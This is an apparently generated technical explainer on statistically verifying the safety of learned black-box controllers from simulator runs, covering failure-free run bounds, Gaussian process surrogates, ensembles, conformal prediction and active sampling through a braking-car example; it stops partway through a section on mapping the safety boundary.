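# Verifying the safety of learned black-box controllers from simulator runs

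## What simulator runs can establish about an unknown controller

A controller is the part of an automated system that turns measurements into commands. In a car with automatic emergency braking, it reads the speed and the distance to the obstacle ahead and sets the braking force many times a second. Engineers have long written controllers as explicit rules or equations, but many are now produced by machine learning. One method is reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts the controller by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. The result is usually a neural network, a very long formula whose numbers (its weights) are set by training rather than by hand.

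The people who must decide whether a learned controller is safe often cannot look inside it. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of telecommunications operators, who buy from several vendors and need to check learned policies that will tilt antennas and set transmission power. To protect their intellectual property, the vendors may hand over only a sealed program or a remote interface. A black-box controller, in this sense, is one that the evaluator can run without having its code, weights or equations. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2021) uses the term more widely, to include systems whose inner workings are available but too complex to reason about, such as networks with millions or billions of weights.

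The remaining option is to run the controller and observe what it does. This is dangerous on a real road, so evaluators use a simulator. In 2021, Corso and colleagues surveyed this work and sorted it into three tasks: finding any circumstances in which the system fails, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. Most black-box methods of that period searched for failures, and the survey did not cover formal proof. *Algorithms for Validation* (2026), a textbook by Sydney Katz and three of the survey's authors, including Kochenderfer, treats sampling and formal methods within one framework. The methods discussed here combine the two, and the first question is how much a finite number of runs can establish through sampling alone.

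### The problem and a running example

*Distributionally Robust Statistical Verification with Imprecise Neural Networks* (Dutta, Caprio and colleagues, 2024) models the controller and the physics of the machine together as a rule F, which takes the system from its state at one time step, x_t, to its state at the next, x_{t+1}. The two form a closed loop, in which the controller's command changes the state and the new state determines the next command. A run simulates this loop for T steps from a chosen initial state x₀ in a set X₀, producing a trajectory x₀, x₁, …, x_T. A score ψ reduces the trajectory to a single number that measures how well the system met the requirement. For a safety requirement, a score below zero means a violation.

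The evaluator can query the simulator in only one way, by supplying an initial state and receiving the trajectory and its score. If F involves chance, such as sensor noise, the same initial state can produce different scores across runs.

In one example, a car approaches a stationary obstacle. Its initial state consists of the starting gap g, from 50 to 100 metres, and the speed v, from 10 to 24 metres per second (36 to 86 km/h). The score is the smallest gap during the run. The simulator keeps moving the car after contact, so a collision gives a negative score, and −3 means the car needed three more metres to stop. Corso and colleagues list this quantity, the miss distance, as a common choice when the requirement is to avoid collisions.

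If the controller braked at a constant 6 m/s² from the first instant, the car would stop after v²/12 metres and the score would be g − v²/12. The worst initial state would be the shortest gap with the highest speed, 50 metres at 24 m/s. The car would stop there with 2 metres to spare, so the algebra would prove every initial state safe without any simulation.

A learned controller provides no such formula. When its weights are available, an exhaustive analysis is still possible in principle, though it takes a lot of computation. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) studies a system similar to the braking example, a car that has to stop behind a stationary vehicle while a neural network sets the braking force from camera images. A second network replaces the camera. The method combines one, two or three time steps of the control loop into a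 single network, then works backwards in time to find states that are guaranteed to be safe. Combining more than three steps became impractical because the analysis time grew with the size of the network. *POLAR-Express* (2023), a tool that encloses all the states a closed loop can reach, has a related difficulty because the network and the machine are both nonlinear and feedback couples them. Both methods need the controller's equations as input, so an evaluator who has only a black-box controller cannot use either.

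One way around the obstacle is to fit a neural network, called a surrogate, to the recorded runs so that it predicts the score from the initial state. The evaluator then runs more simulations where the surrogate is most uncertain and refits it, a procedure known as active learning. Because the evaluator knows the surrogate's weights, a neural network verifier, a program that proves bounds on a network's output over a whole set of inputs, can find the lowest score the surrogate predicts for any initial state in the set. Dutta and colleagues combine the surrogate, active learning and verification, and use one verifier, Sherlock, both to locate the most uncertain initial states and to compute the lowest prediction. The resulting proof is about the surrogate. It applies to the car only to the extent that the evaluator can bound the difference between the surrogate's predictions and the simulated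 scores, and the evidence about that difference also comes from runs.

### Three kinds of guarantee

The sentence "this car brakes safely" has several possible meanings, and they differ greatly in how much evidence they need.

A guarantee for every initial state means that the score ψ(x₀) is zero or more for all x₀ in X₀, so no combination of gap and speed in the permitted range leads to a collision.

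*A guarantee for one distribution.* The evaluator fixes a probability distribution P over the initial states, such as the uniform distribution, which makes all gaps and speeds in the range equally likely. The guarantee is that when x₀ is drawn from P, the probability of a negative score is at most p. The evaluator infers this bound from random runs, which may be unrepresentative by chance, so the guarantee holds with confidence 1 − δ, where δ is the permitted risk of an unrepresentative sample.

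*A guarantee for a family of distributions* gives one bound on the probability of failure that holds for every distribution in a stated set. Dutta and colleagues look for a threshold ε and a family of distributions such that, when the initial states are drawn from any member of the family, the score is at least ε with probability at least 1 − 1/λ. The evaluator chooses λ, which must exceed 1 for the bound to be informative. Dutta and colleagues seek this guarantee because nobody can predict exactly which states a system will meet in use, and a guarantee for a single distribution may no longer hold if the distribution shifts between testing and deployment.

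A small defect in the braking controller shows how the three guarantees differ. Suppose the car collides whenever the gap is below 51 metres and the speed is above 23 m/s, and stops safely otherwise. These states cover one fiftieth of the range of gaps and one fourteenth of the range of speeds, so they make up one part in 700 of the initial states. The guarantee for every initial state is therefore false, but the guarantee for the uniform distribution with p = 0.01 is true, since the car fails in about 0.14 per cent of runs. On a road where a tenth of all encounters start in one of these states, the car collides in a tenth of encounters.

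Whether a guarantee for a family of distributions protects anyone on that road depends on how wide the family is. If the family contains all distributions that make no region more than five times as likely as the uniform distribution does, the failure probability is at most 5/700, or 0.7 per cent, which is within the bound of one per cent. With a factor of ten, it can reach 1.4 per cent, which exceeds the bound. If the family contains every distribution, it includes the one that always picks the worst initial state. For a simulator without randomness, a guarantee for that family is then as strong as a guarantee for every initial state, for any p below 1.

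### A failure that every run misses

A hypothetical braking controller, A, stops the car safely from every initial state in the range. A second controller, B, does exactly what A does, except that it never brakes if its first speed reading is between 17.300 and 17.301 metres per second.

If speeds are drawn uniformly between 10 and 24 m/s, a run has about one chance in 14,000 of starting in that band. The probability that every run misses the band is 93 per cent for a thousand runs and 49 per cent for ten thousand. If an evaluator tests B and every run misses the band, the records are the same as those A would have produced. Any procedure that leads the evaluator to conclude from these records that A is safe everywhere would also lead to the same, false conclusion about B.

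Testing more speeds does not remove the problem, because a controller could still fail between any two neighbouring speeds tested. Choosing each run based on earlier results does not help either. As long as the simulator returns the same results for both controllers, the procedure will choose the same runs for both. *POLAR-Express* states that, in simulation-based testing generally, sampling from a set of initial states cannot establish that no trajectory from that set leads to a collision. Corso and colleagues likewise note that proving a black box has no failures may take a prohibitively large, possibly infinite, number of samples.

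Controller B is contrived, and it is an empirical question how often learned controllers have slivers like this. But Corso and colleagues warn that failures can be extremely rare in mature systems, which are the ones that come up for approval. To rule out B, the evaluator needs knowledge from outside the runs, such as a limit on how fast the score can change with the initial state.

### The bound from failure-free runs

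Runs do support a guarantee for one distribution, and the derivation takes three lines. Let the evaluator draw N initial states independently from P and run the simulator once from each. Suppose that the true failure probability under P is at least p. Each run then passes with probability at most 1 − p, and because the runs are independent, all N pass with probability at most

(1 − p)^N.

If N is large enough to push this number below δ, a controller with a failure probability of p or more will rarely get through. Solving for N gives

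N ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − p).

For 95 per cent confidence, δ is 0.05. To rule out a failure probability of one in a hundred, the evaluator needs 299 failure-free runs, since ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.07. Ruling out one in a million takes about 3 million. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so the number of runs needed at this confidence is roughly 3/p.

| Failure probability to rule out | Failure-free runs, 95% confidence | Failure-free runs, 99% confidence |
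|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 59 | 90 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.0001 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 0.000001 | 2,995,731 | 4,605,168 |

Raising the confidence level from 95 to 99 per cent requires about half as many runs again, while lowering the bound on the failure probability by a factor of ten requires ten times as many. If a run takes one second, 299 runs take five minutes and 3 million take five weeks on a single machine. The formula does not include the number of components in the initial state, so a car with two and a humanoid robot with a hundred need the same number of runs.

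The bound holds only if the runs are independent draws from the distribution specified in the guarantee, and these conditions are easy to break. Runs selected by an active-learning procedure do not qualify, because the procedure placed them where the surrogate was uncertain. If the simulator is random, each run needs fresh random numbers as well as a fresh initial state.

The 95 per cent confidence describes the test: a controller that fails in at least one per cent of runs has at most a 5 per cent chance of surviving 299 runs. The probability that an approved controller is good may differ from 95 per cent, because it also depends on how many bad controllers vendors submit. A vendor who submits twenty variants, each with a failure probability of exactly one per cent, has about a 64 per cent chance that at least one passes. An evaluator who expects resubmissions can guard against this by dividing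 δ by the number of attempts.

### Certifying a policy behind an interface

CORE-RL, which GS and colleagues published in October 2026, applies this kind of counting to policies that the evaluator can only query, by sending an observation and receiving an action. To imitate vendors, GS and colleagues trained policies with four reinforcement-learning algorithms on three simulated tasks, with a four-legged robot, a car and a simple point-shaped robot. Two of the algorithms, PPO and TRPO, optimise only for reward. The other two are their "Lagrangian" variants, which also penalise unsafe behaviour during training. They then froze the policies and treated them as black boxes.

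A run counts as a failure if the policy misses the goal of the task or if its accumulated safety cost exceeds a budget of 100. The definition includes the goal because a policy can stay within the safety budget by ending its runs early, without doing anything useful. Each policy went through 10,000 runs per test condition and passed if the upper bound on its failure probability, at 90 per cent confidence, was at most 0.05. The permitted 10 per cent risk of error is shared across several noise settings, so the confidence applies to all of them together.

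Most policies fail at least sometimes, and the failure-free formula covers only the case where no run fails, so GS and colleagues use its generalisation, the Clopper–Pearson bound. After k failures in N runs, the upper bound is the failure probability p at which k or fewer failures would occur with probability δ. For k = 0, this reduces to (1 − p)^N = δ.

Without added noise, two of the twelve policies passed, both trained with TRPO-Lagrangian. The one for the four-legged robot failed in 0.8 per cent of runs (upper bound 1.0 per cent), and the one for the point robot failed in 2.9 per cent (upper bound 3.3 per cent). The TRPO-Lagrangian policy for the car failed in 4.6 per cent of runs, and its upper bound of 5.1 per cent exceeded the threshold. Some of the rejected policies performed their tasks very well. Plain PPO reached the goal in all 10,000 car runs but broke the safety budget in a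 fifth of them. Plain TRPO failed the four-legged robot's task in 1.5 per cent of runs but broke the budget in 99.8 per cent.

When the observed rate is close to the threshold, whether a controller passes depends partly on chance. The car policy that missed the threshold at 4.6 per cent passed at 4.4 per cent when GS and colleagues added a little noise to its commands. The noise is unlikely to have improved its driving. With 10,000 runs, chance alone moves the observed rate by about 0.2 percentage points, which is at least as much as the difference between the two results.

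The choice of budget matters far more than this, and more runs cannot correct for a score that measures the wrong thing. For the TRPO-Lagrangian policy on the four-legged robot, under small bounded perturbations, the average upper bound is 3 per cent with a budget of 100, 38 per cent with a budget of 50, and 80 per cent with a budget of 25, which was the cost limit during training.

GS and colleagues also calculate how many runs a certificate needs at this threshold and confidence: 45 with no failures, 77 with one, 306 with ten and 2,275 with a hundred. They suggest that evaluators start small and add runs only while certification still looks feasible. This saves effort, but it weakens the guarantee unless the evaluator allows for judging the results more than once. For example, a policy that fails in exactly 5 per cent of runs has a 9.9 per cent chance of passing at 45 runs, as intended.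 If an evaluator who has seen one failure may continue to 77 runs and judge again, the risk of a false pass rises by 4.6 percentage points to 14.5 per cent.

The certificates are guarantees for only one distribution, and the noise tests show that the failure rate can be much higher under another. On the point robot, TRPO-Lagrangian's failure rate stayed near 3 per cent even at the highest level of random noise tested in its commands. Half that level of noise in its sensor readings raised the failure rate from 2.9 to 38.9 per cent.

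### The lowest observed score

Counting failures reduces every run to a pass or a fail, so a car that stops 20 centimetres short of the obstacle counts the same as one that stops 20 metres short. Their scores differ, and applying the same formula to scores gives a bound that keeps some of this information.

Let m be the lowest score in N independent runs from the distribution P. Let t be the score that marks off the worst fraction p of runs under P, so that a run scores above t with probability at most 1 − p. The argument does not require knowing t. The score m is too optimistic an estimate of the worst that usually happens only if it is above t. This requires all N runs to score above t, which has probability at most (1 − p)^N. So, with confidence 1 − (1 − p)^N, a new run from P scores below m with probability at most p.

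In the braking example, suppose that 299 runs from uniformly drawn initial states give a smallest gap, m, of 1.4 metres. The evaluator can claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that at most one run in a hundred would come closer than 1.4 metres. Whenever m is zero or more, the bound from failure-free runs follows as a special case. If m is negative, the claim still holds and gives a level that the score rarely falls below. The method requires no surrogate and no assumption about the shape of the distribution of scores.

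*Order Statistics and Probabilistic Robust Control* (Chen and Zhou, 2008), a manuscript that goes back to 1997, credits this result to two independent sources: Khargonekar and Tikku, and Tempo, Bai and Dabbene in *Probabilistic robustness analysis*. Chen and Zhou add that this number of runs is enough even if the distribution of the score has jumps, which happens when a whole region of initial states gives the same score. If the distribution has no jumps, no smaller number is enough.

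Akella, Ahmadi and Ames (2022), in *A Scenario Approach to Risk-Aware Safety-Critical System Verification*, rederived the bound for robots and tested it in simulation. Three robots had to drive to random goals within 30 seconds without coming too close to one another, and the score was negative if they broke either requirement. For a confidence of 99.9999 per cent and p = 0.0275, the formula requires 496 runs, and the study used 500. The lowest score was 0.0103, just above zero. In a further 20,000 runs made as a check, 0.13 per cent scored lower, far below the permitted 2.75 per cent. With six robots, which doubles the number of components in the initial state and the goals, 500 runs were again enough.

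In 50 repetitions of the three-robot experiment, every batch produced a bound that held, but the lowest score in one batch was −2.26, a clear failure. One evaluator could therefore see no failures in 500 runs while another saw a clear failure in the same system, and both would have reported true bounds. The bound limits how often runs score below m, but not how far below m they fall. A car with a smallest observed gap of 1.4 metres may still hit the obstacle at full speed in the remaining one per cent of runs.

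In *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022) used the lowest score as a test that a controller has to pass in simulation before it steers a real machine. They applied it to small wheeled robots and a four-legged robot. For each of N runs, they drew an initial state and a controller setting at random, simulated one trajectory with random disturbances and recorded its score. They included an allowance in the simulator for its measured inaccuracy, because otherwise the bound would apply only to the simulator.

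Neither the failure count nor the lowest score takes into account where the initial states were. If the ten smallest gaps in the braking runs all came from speeds above 22 m/s, an engineer would look there next and expect the gap to shrink further towards 24 m/s. A surrogate can learn this pattern and predict scores for initial states that nobody has simulated, but its predictions are sometimes wrong, and the evaluator needs to know by how much.

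## Estimating how wrong the surrogate may be

An evaluator can use an estimate of the surrogate's error to decide where further runs are needed or as part of a guarantee. For choosing runs, the estimate only has to rank the initial states in roughly the right order, and a poor ranking only wastes simulator time. In a guarantee, the size of the estimate matters too. If the evaluator relies on an error of at most two metres and the true error is three, a car that collides may pass. Gaussian processes, ensembles of networks and conformal prediction all produce such estimates, but few of them are suitable for both uses.

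### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process is a surrogate that supplies its own measure of uncertainty. It treats the scores at different initial states as random quantities with a joint normal distribution. The evaluator chooses a kernel k(x, x′), a function that sets how strongly the scores at x and x′ are correlated, usually so that nearby states have similar scores. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, give the predicted mean μ and standard deviation σ after a set of runs with scores y:

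μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ y

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ k(x)

K holds the kernel values between pairs of runs, k(x) holds those between x and each run, and λ is the assumed variance of the noise in the scores. The scores appear only in the first formula, so with a fixed kernel, σ depends on where the runs started and not on what happened in them.

In the braking-car example, suppose the gap is fixed at 60 metres, the simulator has no randomness, and the kernel on the speed v is 400·exp(−|v − v′|/10). After a single run at 20 m/s, σ is zero at that speed, 8.5 metres at 21 m/s and 14.8 metres at 24 m/s. σ is largest at the speed that the runs cover worst, so an evaluator can use it to choose the next run.

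A guarantee needs a band that contains the true score everywhere:

|ψ(x) − μ(x)| ≤ β σ(x) for every x.

The difficulty lies in choosing β. A current form, in *Exploration strategies for Gaussian process bandit optimization with inference regret guarantees* (2026), is

β² = C² + (2R²/λ)(γ + ln(1/δ)),

where R limits the size of the noise and γ is the most information that this number of runs could yield about the score. The band then holds with probability at least 1 − δ, for all initial states and any number of runs at once. It remains valid when each run depends on earlier results, which the failure-counting bounds do not allow.

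The assumption is that the constant C is at least the norm of the true score function. This norm is defined in the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space, a space of functions built from weighted sums of kernel curves centred at different states. For the kernel in the example, the norm grows with the height and steepness of the score. Constant braking at 6 m/s² gives the score 60 − v²/12, whose norm is 2.7. Because there is no noise, an evaluator who somehow knew that the norm was at most 3 could set β = 3. Then 21 runs spaced 0.7 m/s apart would lift the lower edge of the band above zero at every speed, which would guarantee safety for every initial state with this gap.

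The contrived controller that fails to brake only at speeds between 17.300 and 17.301 m/s could pass the same 21 runs. Even if its score dipped continuously from 35 metres to zero and back within that interval, the norm would be about 250. Setting C = 3 excludes such a controller by assumption.

### Where the norm bound could come from

According to *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025), nobody can currently derive a bound on the function's norm from typical engineering knowledge. *Uniform Error and Posterior Variance Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* (2021) adds that a suitable bound can be hard to determine even for a known function. For example, the function space of the popular squared exponential kernel, whose correlations follow a bell curve, contains no polynomials, so the simple formula 60 − v²/12 has no finite norm there.

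Runs alone give only a lower limit on the norm, because Gaussian process regression fits noise-free scores with the function that has the smallest norm of all those that match them. Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026), in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, make an upper estimate by measuring how this smallest norm grows as the grid of runs becomes finer, then extrapolating. In 16 tests with a known norm, the estimate was at or above the true value in 15 and less than 0.01 per cent below it in the other. The method needs exact scores and a dense grid, which limits it to a few inputs. It also assumes that the score is smooth enough for the extrapolation to hold, and a dip between grid points would not change the estimate.

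In practice, many implementations set β to 2, 3 or 4, with no guarantee that the band contains the true function. Fiedler and colleagues tested β = 2 on 100 random functions that satisfied the norm assumption, with 10,000 noisy data sets for each. On average, the true function left the band somewhere in 27 per cent of the data sets, and the rate varied greatly between functions. They then ran SafeOpt, an algorithm designed to tune a system while avoiding unsafe settings, 10,000 times on one such function. It tried an unsafe setting in 2,862 of those runs.

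Ghosh, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2018), in *Verifying Controllers Against Adversarial Examples with Bayesian Optimization*, applied such bands to black-box controllers. They proved that a system is safe, with probability 1 − δ, if the lower edge of the band is above zero everywhere and the norm bound is correct. They also showed that an ordinary safety requirement can break the smoothness assumption, because joining requirements with "and" or "or" means taking the minimum or maximum of several scores, which has kinks. When they fitted one Gaussian process to the maximum of a sine and a cosine, the 95 per cent band missed the true curve, and the search for the lowest point failed in 5 of 15 trials. When they fitted a separate process to each curve, all 15 trials succeeded within about five steps.

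### More than ten inputs

The braking car has two inputs, but a robot's initial state can have dozens. A grid with ten values per input takes 100 runs for two inputs and ten billion for ten, or about 317 years at one second per run. With fewer runs, most initial states are far from every run. *Understanding High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (Papenmeier, Poloczek and Nardi, 2025) explains that the typical distance between random points in a unit cube grows with the square root of the number of inputs. Unless the kernel correlates distant states, μ and σ at those states return to the values they had before any run. Long distances can also stall the procedure that fits the kernel to the data. Computing time further limits the number of runs, since it grows with the cube of that number for an exact Gaussian process.

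Recent versions can search over many more inputs. Doumont, Fan and colleagues (2025) report in *We Still Don't Understand High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* that simple implementations could do worse than random search beyond ten inputs. Their own method, a nearly linear model, matched the best available methods on problems with 60 to more than 6,000 inputs, using 1,000 evaluations. Ghosh and colleagues had already found more collisions than random testing did in a braking problem with 100 inputs, one sensor reading per time step.

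A surrogate can guide a search well and still predict poorly. On test points spread over the whole space, the linear model of Doumont and colleagues generally predicted worse than a standard Gaussian process, although it searched as well or better. Papenmeier and colleagues attribute success at around 1,000 inputs to local search near the best points found so far, not to a well-fitted surrogate. One popular remedy is to make the kernel correlate states over longer distances. This narrows the band between runs, but it also raises the norm of any score that changes quickly, so the narrower band requires a stronger assumption.

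Methods that reduce the computation don't restore the guarantee either. *Information-Based Calibration of Uncertainty Quantification in Product-of-Experts Gaussian Process Models* (2026) combines many small Gaussian processes and has to correct variances that are too large. Gyamfi (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Built-in Input Dimension Reduction for Gaussian Process Modeling*, still calls the classic method generally infeasible for modern simulators with many inputs, and looks for a few combinations of inputs that matter, which works if such combinations exist. Recent progress has changed little for guarantees over a dozen or more inputs.

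### Ensembles of networks

Neural networks handle many inputs and many runs better, but a single network returns a prediction with no measure of its uncertainty. A common remedy is to train several networks and use the spread of their predictions as that measure. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) trains each network on all the data and varies only the random starting weights and the order of the data.

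Training pushes all the networks towards the recorded scores at the simulated states. Many functions fit those scores equally well but differ at other states, and the starting weights influence which one a network learns. A linear model with more weights than runs shows the mechanism exactly. Gradient descent changes its weights only in directions that affect the predictions at the runs. The part of the starting weights that has no effect there stays the same, so models that differ in that part make different predictions at new states. *Deep Ensembles* (2019) found a related effect in full-sized networks, where different starting points led to different functions but variations around a single trained network stayed similar.

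In the same linear model, doubling the scale of the starting weights doubles the spread but leaves the runs and the true score unchanged, so the spread cannot be read as an error in metres. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that in this setting the ensemble's variance can be too large or too small by any factor, depending on that scale.

The car in the earlier example collides only at gaps below 51 metres and speeds above 23 m/s, and here it brakes at a constant 6 m/s² everywhere else. If the evaluator simulates 300 initial states drawn uniformly, the chance that none lies in the failure region is 65 per cent. If none does, three networks trained on those runs learn the smooth pattern of constant braking. At a gap of 50.5 metres and a speed of 23.5 m/s, that pattern gives a score of 4.5 metres, and the networks might predict 4.3, 4.5 and 4.7. If the simulator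 would return −20 there, the predictions are within 0.4 metres of one another, but each is wrong by more than 24 metres.

Thirty networks would do no better than three, because none of the runs show the defect. An imprecise neural network, whose highest and lowest outputs form an interval, has the same limitation if these runs are its only evidence. The evaluator might still get lucky in this example, because the defect lies in a corner of the range, where networks often disagree more. If the defect were instead confined to a narrow band around 17.3 m/s, with runs on both sides, the networks would have no such tendency to disagree.

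Shared errors also occur in practice. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found that independently trained networks of one widely used type made very similar predictions, even when conditions changed and their errors grew. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), on surrogates for engineering simulators, warns against reading the spread of predictions as a calibrated error interval. Disagreement between networks is a useful reason to run the simulator again, but the surrogate may still be wrong where they agree, so their agreement is not evidence that it is right.

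### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction measures the surrogate error directly, on runs that the surrogate has never seen. It needs no assumption about how smooth the score is or how the surrogate works. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, describe the usual version, which goes as follows:

1. Train the surrogate on one set of runs, then freeze it.
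2. Draw m new initial states independently from the distribution P and simulate each one. These are the calibration runs.
3. For each calibration run, compute the surrogate error R = |ψ(x) − ψ̂(x)|, where ψ̂ is the surrogate's prediction.
4. Choose a miss rate ε, sort the errors from smallest to largest, and take the one with rank r = ⌈(m + 1)(1 − ε)⌉, rounding up to a whole number. Call this error q.
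5. For a new initial state x from P, predict that the score lies between ψ̂(x) − q and ψ̂(x) + q.

The training runs may come from any source, including an active-learning procedure, but the calibration runs and the new state must come from P. If the distribution in deployment is different, the evaluator needs a wider interval. *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift* (Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh, 2024) shows how to calculate one for limited shifts.

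The proof that the interval works relies on exchangeability, which means that the order of the data carries no information. The m calibration errors and the new run's error all come from the same distribution and the same frozen surrogate, so the new error is equally likely to have any rank among the m + 1. It therefore has probability r/(m + 1) of being among the r smallest. If it is, at most r − 1 calibration errors lie below it, so it cannot exceed q, the r-th smallest calibration error. Since r is at least (m + 1)(1 − ε), the coverage is at least 1 − ε. Ties between errors can only increase coverage.

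If the rank r exceeds the number of calibration runs m, no error has that rank and the interval is infinite. Avoiding this requires m ≥ (1 − ε)/ε, which is 19 runs for ε = 0.05. With 19 runs, r = 20 × 0.95 = 19, so q is the largest error. With 18 runs, 19 × 0.95 = 18.05, which rounds up to r = 19 and exceeds m.

With 99 calibration runs, r = 100 × 0.95 = 95. If the 95th smallest error in the braking example is 1.8 metres and the surrogate predicts a smallest gap of 4.5 metres, the interval runs from 2.7 to 6.3 metres. At most four calibration errors are above 1.8 metres, and their size does not affect the interval. Only predictions that are too high matter for safety, so the evaluator can instead rank the signed errors ψ̂(x) − ψ(x) and use the same proof to obtain only a lower bound on ψ(x).

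### One calibration set and one initial state

The conformal method needs only 19 runs, whereas the failure-free formula needed 59 to rule out a failure probability of 5 per cent. It needs fewer because its 95 per cent is an average over calibration sets as well as over new runs. An evaluator has only one calibration set, and the q computed from it may by chance be too small to cover 95 per cent of new runs.

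For a fixed set, Lindemann and colleagues give the exact distribution of the coverage when the errors vary continuously. It is a Beta distribution, a standard distribution for quantities between 0 and 1, with parameters r and m + 1 − r. With 99 runs, these parameters are 95 and 5, so the coverage has a mean of 95 per cent and a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points.

| Calibration runs | Rank of q | Chance that coverage is below 95% | Coverage that 95% of calibration sets exceed |
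|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 19 | 38% | 85.4% |
| 99 | 95 | 44% | 91.0% |
| 999 | 950 | 48% | 93.8% |

More runs make a large shortfall unlikely, but almost half of all calibration sets still fall slightly short. With 99 runs, an evaluator who wants 95 per cent coverage with 95 per cent confidence can use the 98th smallest error instead of the 95th. If the evaluator uses the largest error, 59 runs are enough, as in the failure-free formula. *Safe and Stable Neural Network Dynamical Systems for Robot Motion Planning* (Binny, Anand and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of calculation to check learned robot motions on random states, with both coverage and confidence at 99 per cent.

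Even with a higher rank, coverage is still an average over initial states. In the braking example, speeds above 23.5 m/s make up 3.6 per cent of the range. If the surrogate's error exceeds q at every one of these speeds, and the interval is correct for 98.5 per cent of the other initial states, the overall coverage is still 95 per cent. A driver who always approaches at 24 m/s would get a wrong interval every time. Extra calibration runs would only make the estimate of overall coverage more precise.

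Lindemann and colleagues note that coverage at each separate input is impossible to guarantee without further assumptions, such as a finite number of inputs. An evaluator can partly address this by dividing the speed range into bands and calibrating each one separately. Fourteen bands, each 1 m/s wide, need at least 14 × 19 = 266 calibration runs, and each band gets its own q. A failure above 23.5 m/s then fills half of the top band, which is too much for good results at lower speeds to mask. A failure confined to a range of 0.001 m/s can still be masked, since the guarantee within a band is again an average.

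The standard interval has the same width at every initial state within a band, or over the whole range if the evaluator does not divide it. The evaluator therefore has to use σ or disagreement between networks to choose which of those states to simulate next.

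## Choosing which simulations to run

In active learning, the evaluator repeats four steps:

1. Fit the surrogate to all the runs made so far.
2. Choose the initial state at which a selection rule gives its highest (or lowest) value.
3. Run the simulator from that state and record the score.
4. Add the result to the data and refit the surrogate.

The loop ends when the budget runs out, when the surrogate reaches some target, or at the first failure, if one failure is enough to reject the controller. Nearly all the computation goes into the simulator runs, because choosing a state only requires evaluating the surrogate.

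### Three selection rules

Suppose that the braking car again starts with a gap of 60 metres, but that its controller brakes at only 4 m/s². The true score is 60 − v²/8, and the car collides above 21.9 m/s. The evaluator does not know this formula. Runs at 14, 20 and 24 m/s have returned scores of 35.5, 10 and −12 metres. A Gaussian process with the kernel 400·exp(−|v − v′|/10) then makes these predictions at four other speeds:

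| Speed (m/s) | Predicted score μ | Uncertainty σ | μ − 2σ | Predicted chance of a safe stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 23.8 | 14.8 | −5.9 | 95% |
| 17 | 21.8 | 10.8 | 0.2 | 98% |
| 22 | −1.0 | 8.9 | −18.8 | 46% |
| 23 | −6.5 | 7.7 | −21.9 | 20% |

*The largest-uncertainty rule* selects the state with the highest σ(x). Among whole-number speeds this is 10 m/s, the speed farthest from any run. The simulator returns 47.5 metres, which improves the surrogate at low speeds but gives no new information about collisions.

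*The lowest-bound rule* selects the state x with the lowest value of μ(x) − βσ(x), where μ(x) is the predicted score and σ(x) is its uncertainty. With β = 2, it selects 23 m/s, and the score is −6.1. Increasing β shifts runs from states near the worst prediction toward unexplored states.

*The boundary rule* selects the state where the surrogate is least certain whether the car will stop. The predicted chance of a safe stop is p(x) = Φ(μ(x)/σ(x)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and the rule maximises the entropy

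H(x) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which peaks at p = 0.5. It selects 22 m/s, where the score is −0.5. The evaluator now knows that the car stops at 20 m/s and collides at 22, whereas before the boundary could have been anywhere between 20 and 24.

In this example, the lowest-bound and boundary rules select different speeds only after a failure. If the evaluator had made only the two safe runs, at 14 and 20 m/s, both rules would have selected 24 m/s.

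### Searching for the worst case

Ghosh and colleagues use the lowest-bound rule because the same calculation both chooses the next simulation and checks whether the controller can be proved safe. The rule selects the state where the lower edge of the Gaussian process band is lowest. If the edge is above zero there, it is above zero everywhere, as their safety proof requires. Otherwise, the evaluator simulates that state and either finds a failure or learns that the state is safe. Under the same norm assumption, they prove that, with probability 1 − δ, a finite number of runs brings the lowest observed score within any chosen margin of the true minimum.

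The proof requires the exact lowest point of the edge. In practice, Ghosh and colleagues search for it by starting local optimisers from many random states, which can miss it. Dutta and colleagues avoid this problem by searching with a neural network verifier.

In the braking test with 100 sensor readings as inputs, Ghosh and colleagues compared 250 chosen runs with 250 random ones and repeated the comparison ten times. The worst score averaged −0.0138 for the chosen runs and −0.0067 for the random ones. They also tested a learned controller for a simulated robot arm, with six uncertain inputs and 200 runs per method. The search found failures in all ten repetitions, while random testing found none in three of them. All of these controller experiments produced counterexamples and none verified a system, so the claim that the method can verify safety depends on the theorem and its norm bound.

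### Mapping the boundary

The boundary rule is more useful to an evaluator who needs to know which initial states are safe. Quindlen, Topcu and colleagues (2017) proposed the entropy version above in *Active Sampling for Closed-loop Statistical Verification of Uncertain Nonlinear Systems*. They compared it with the largest-uncertainty rule, a rule that picks the predicted score closest to zero, and random choice. All four methods had the same initial runs and the same budget, and they ran each experiment 100 times. They measured error as the share of a fine grid of conditions that the surrogate misclassified as safe or unsafe.

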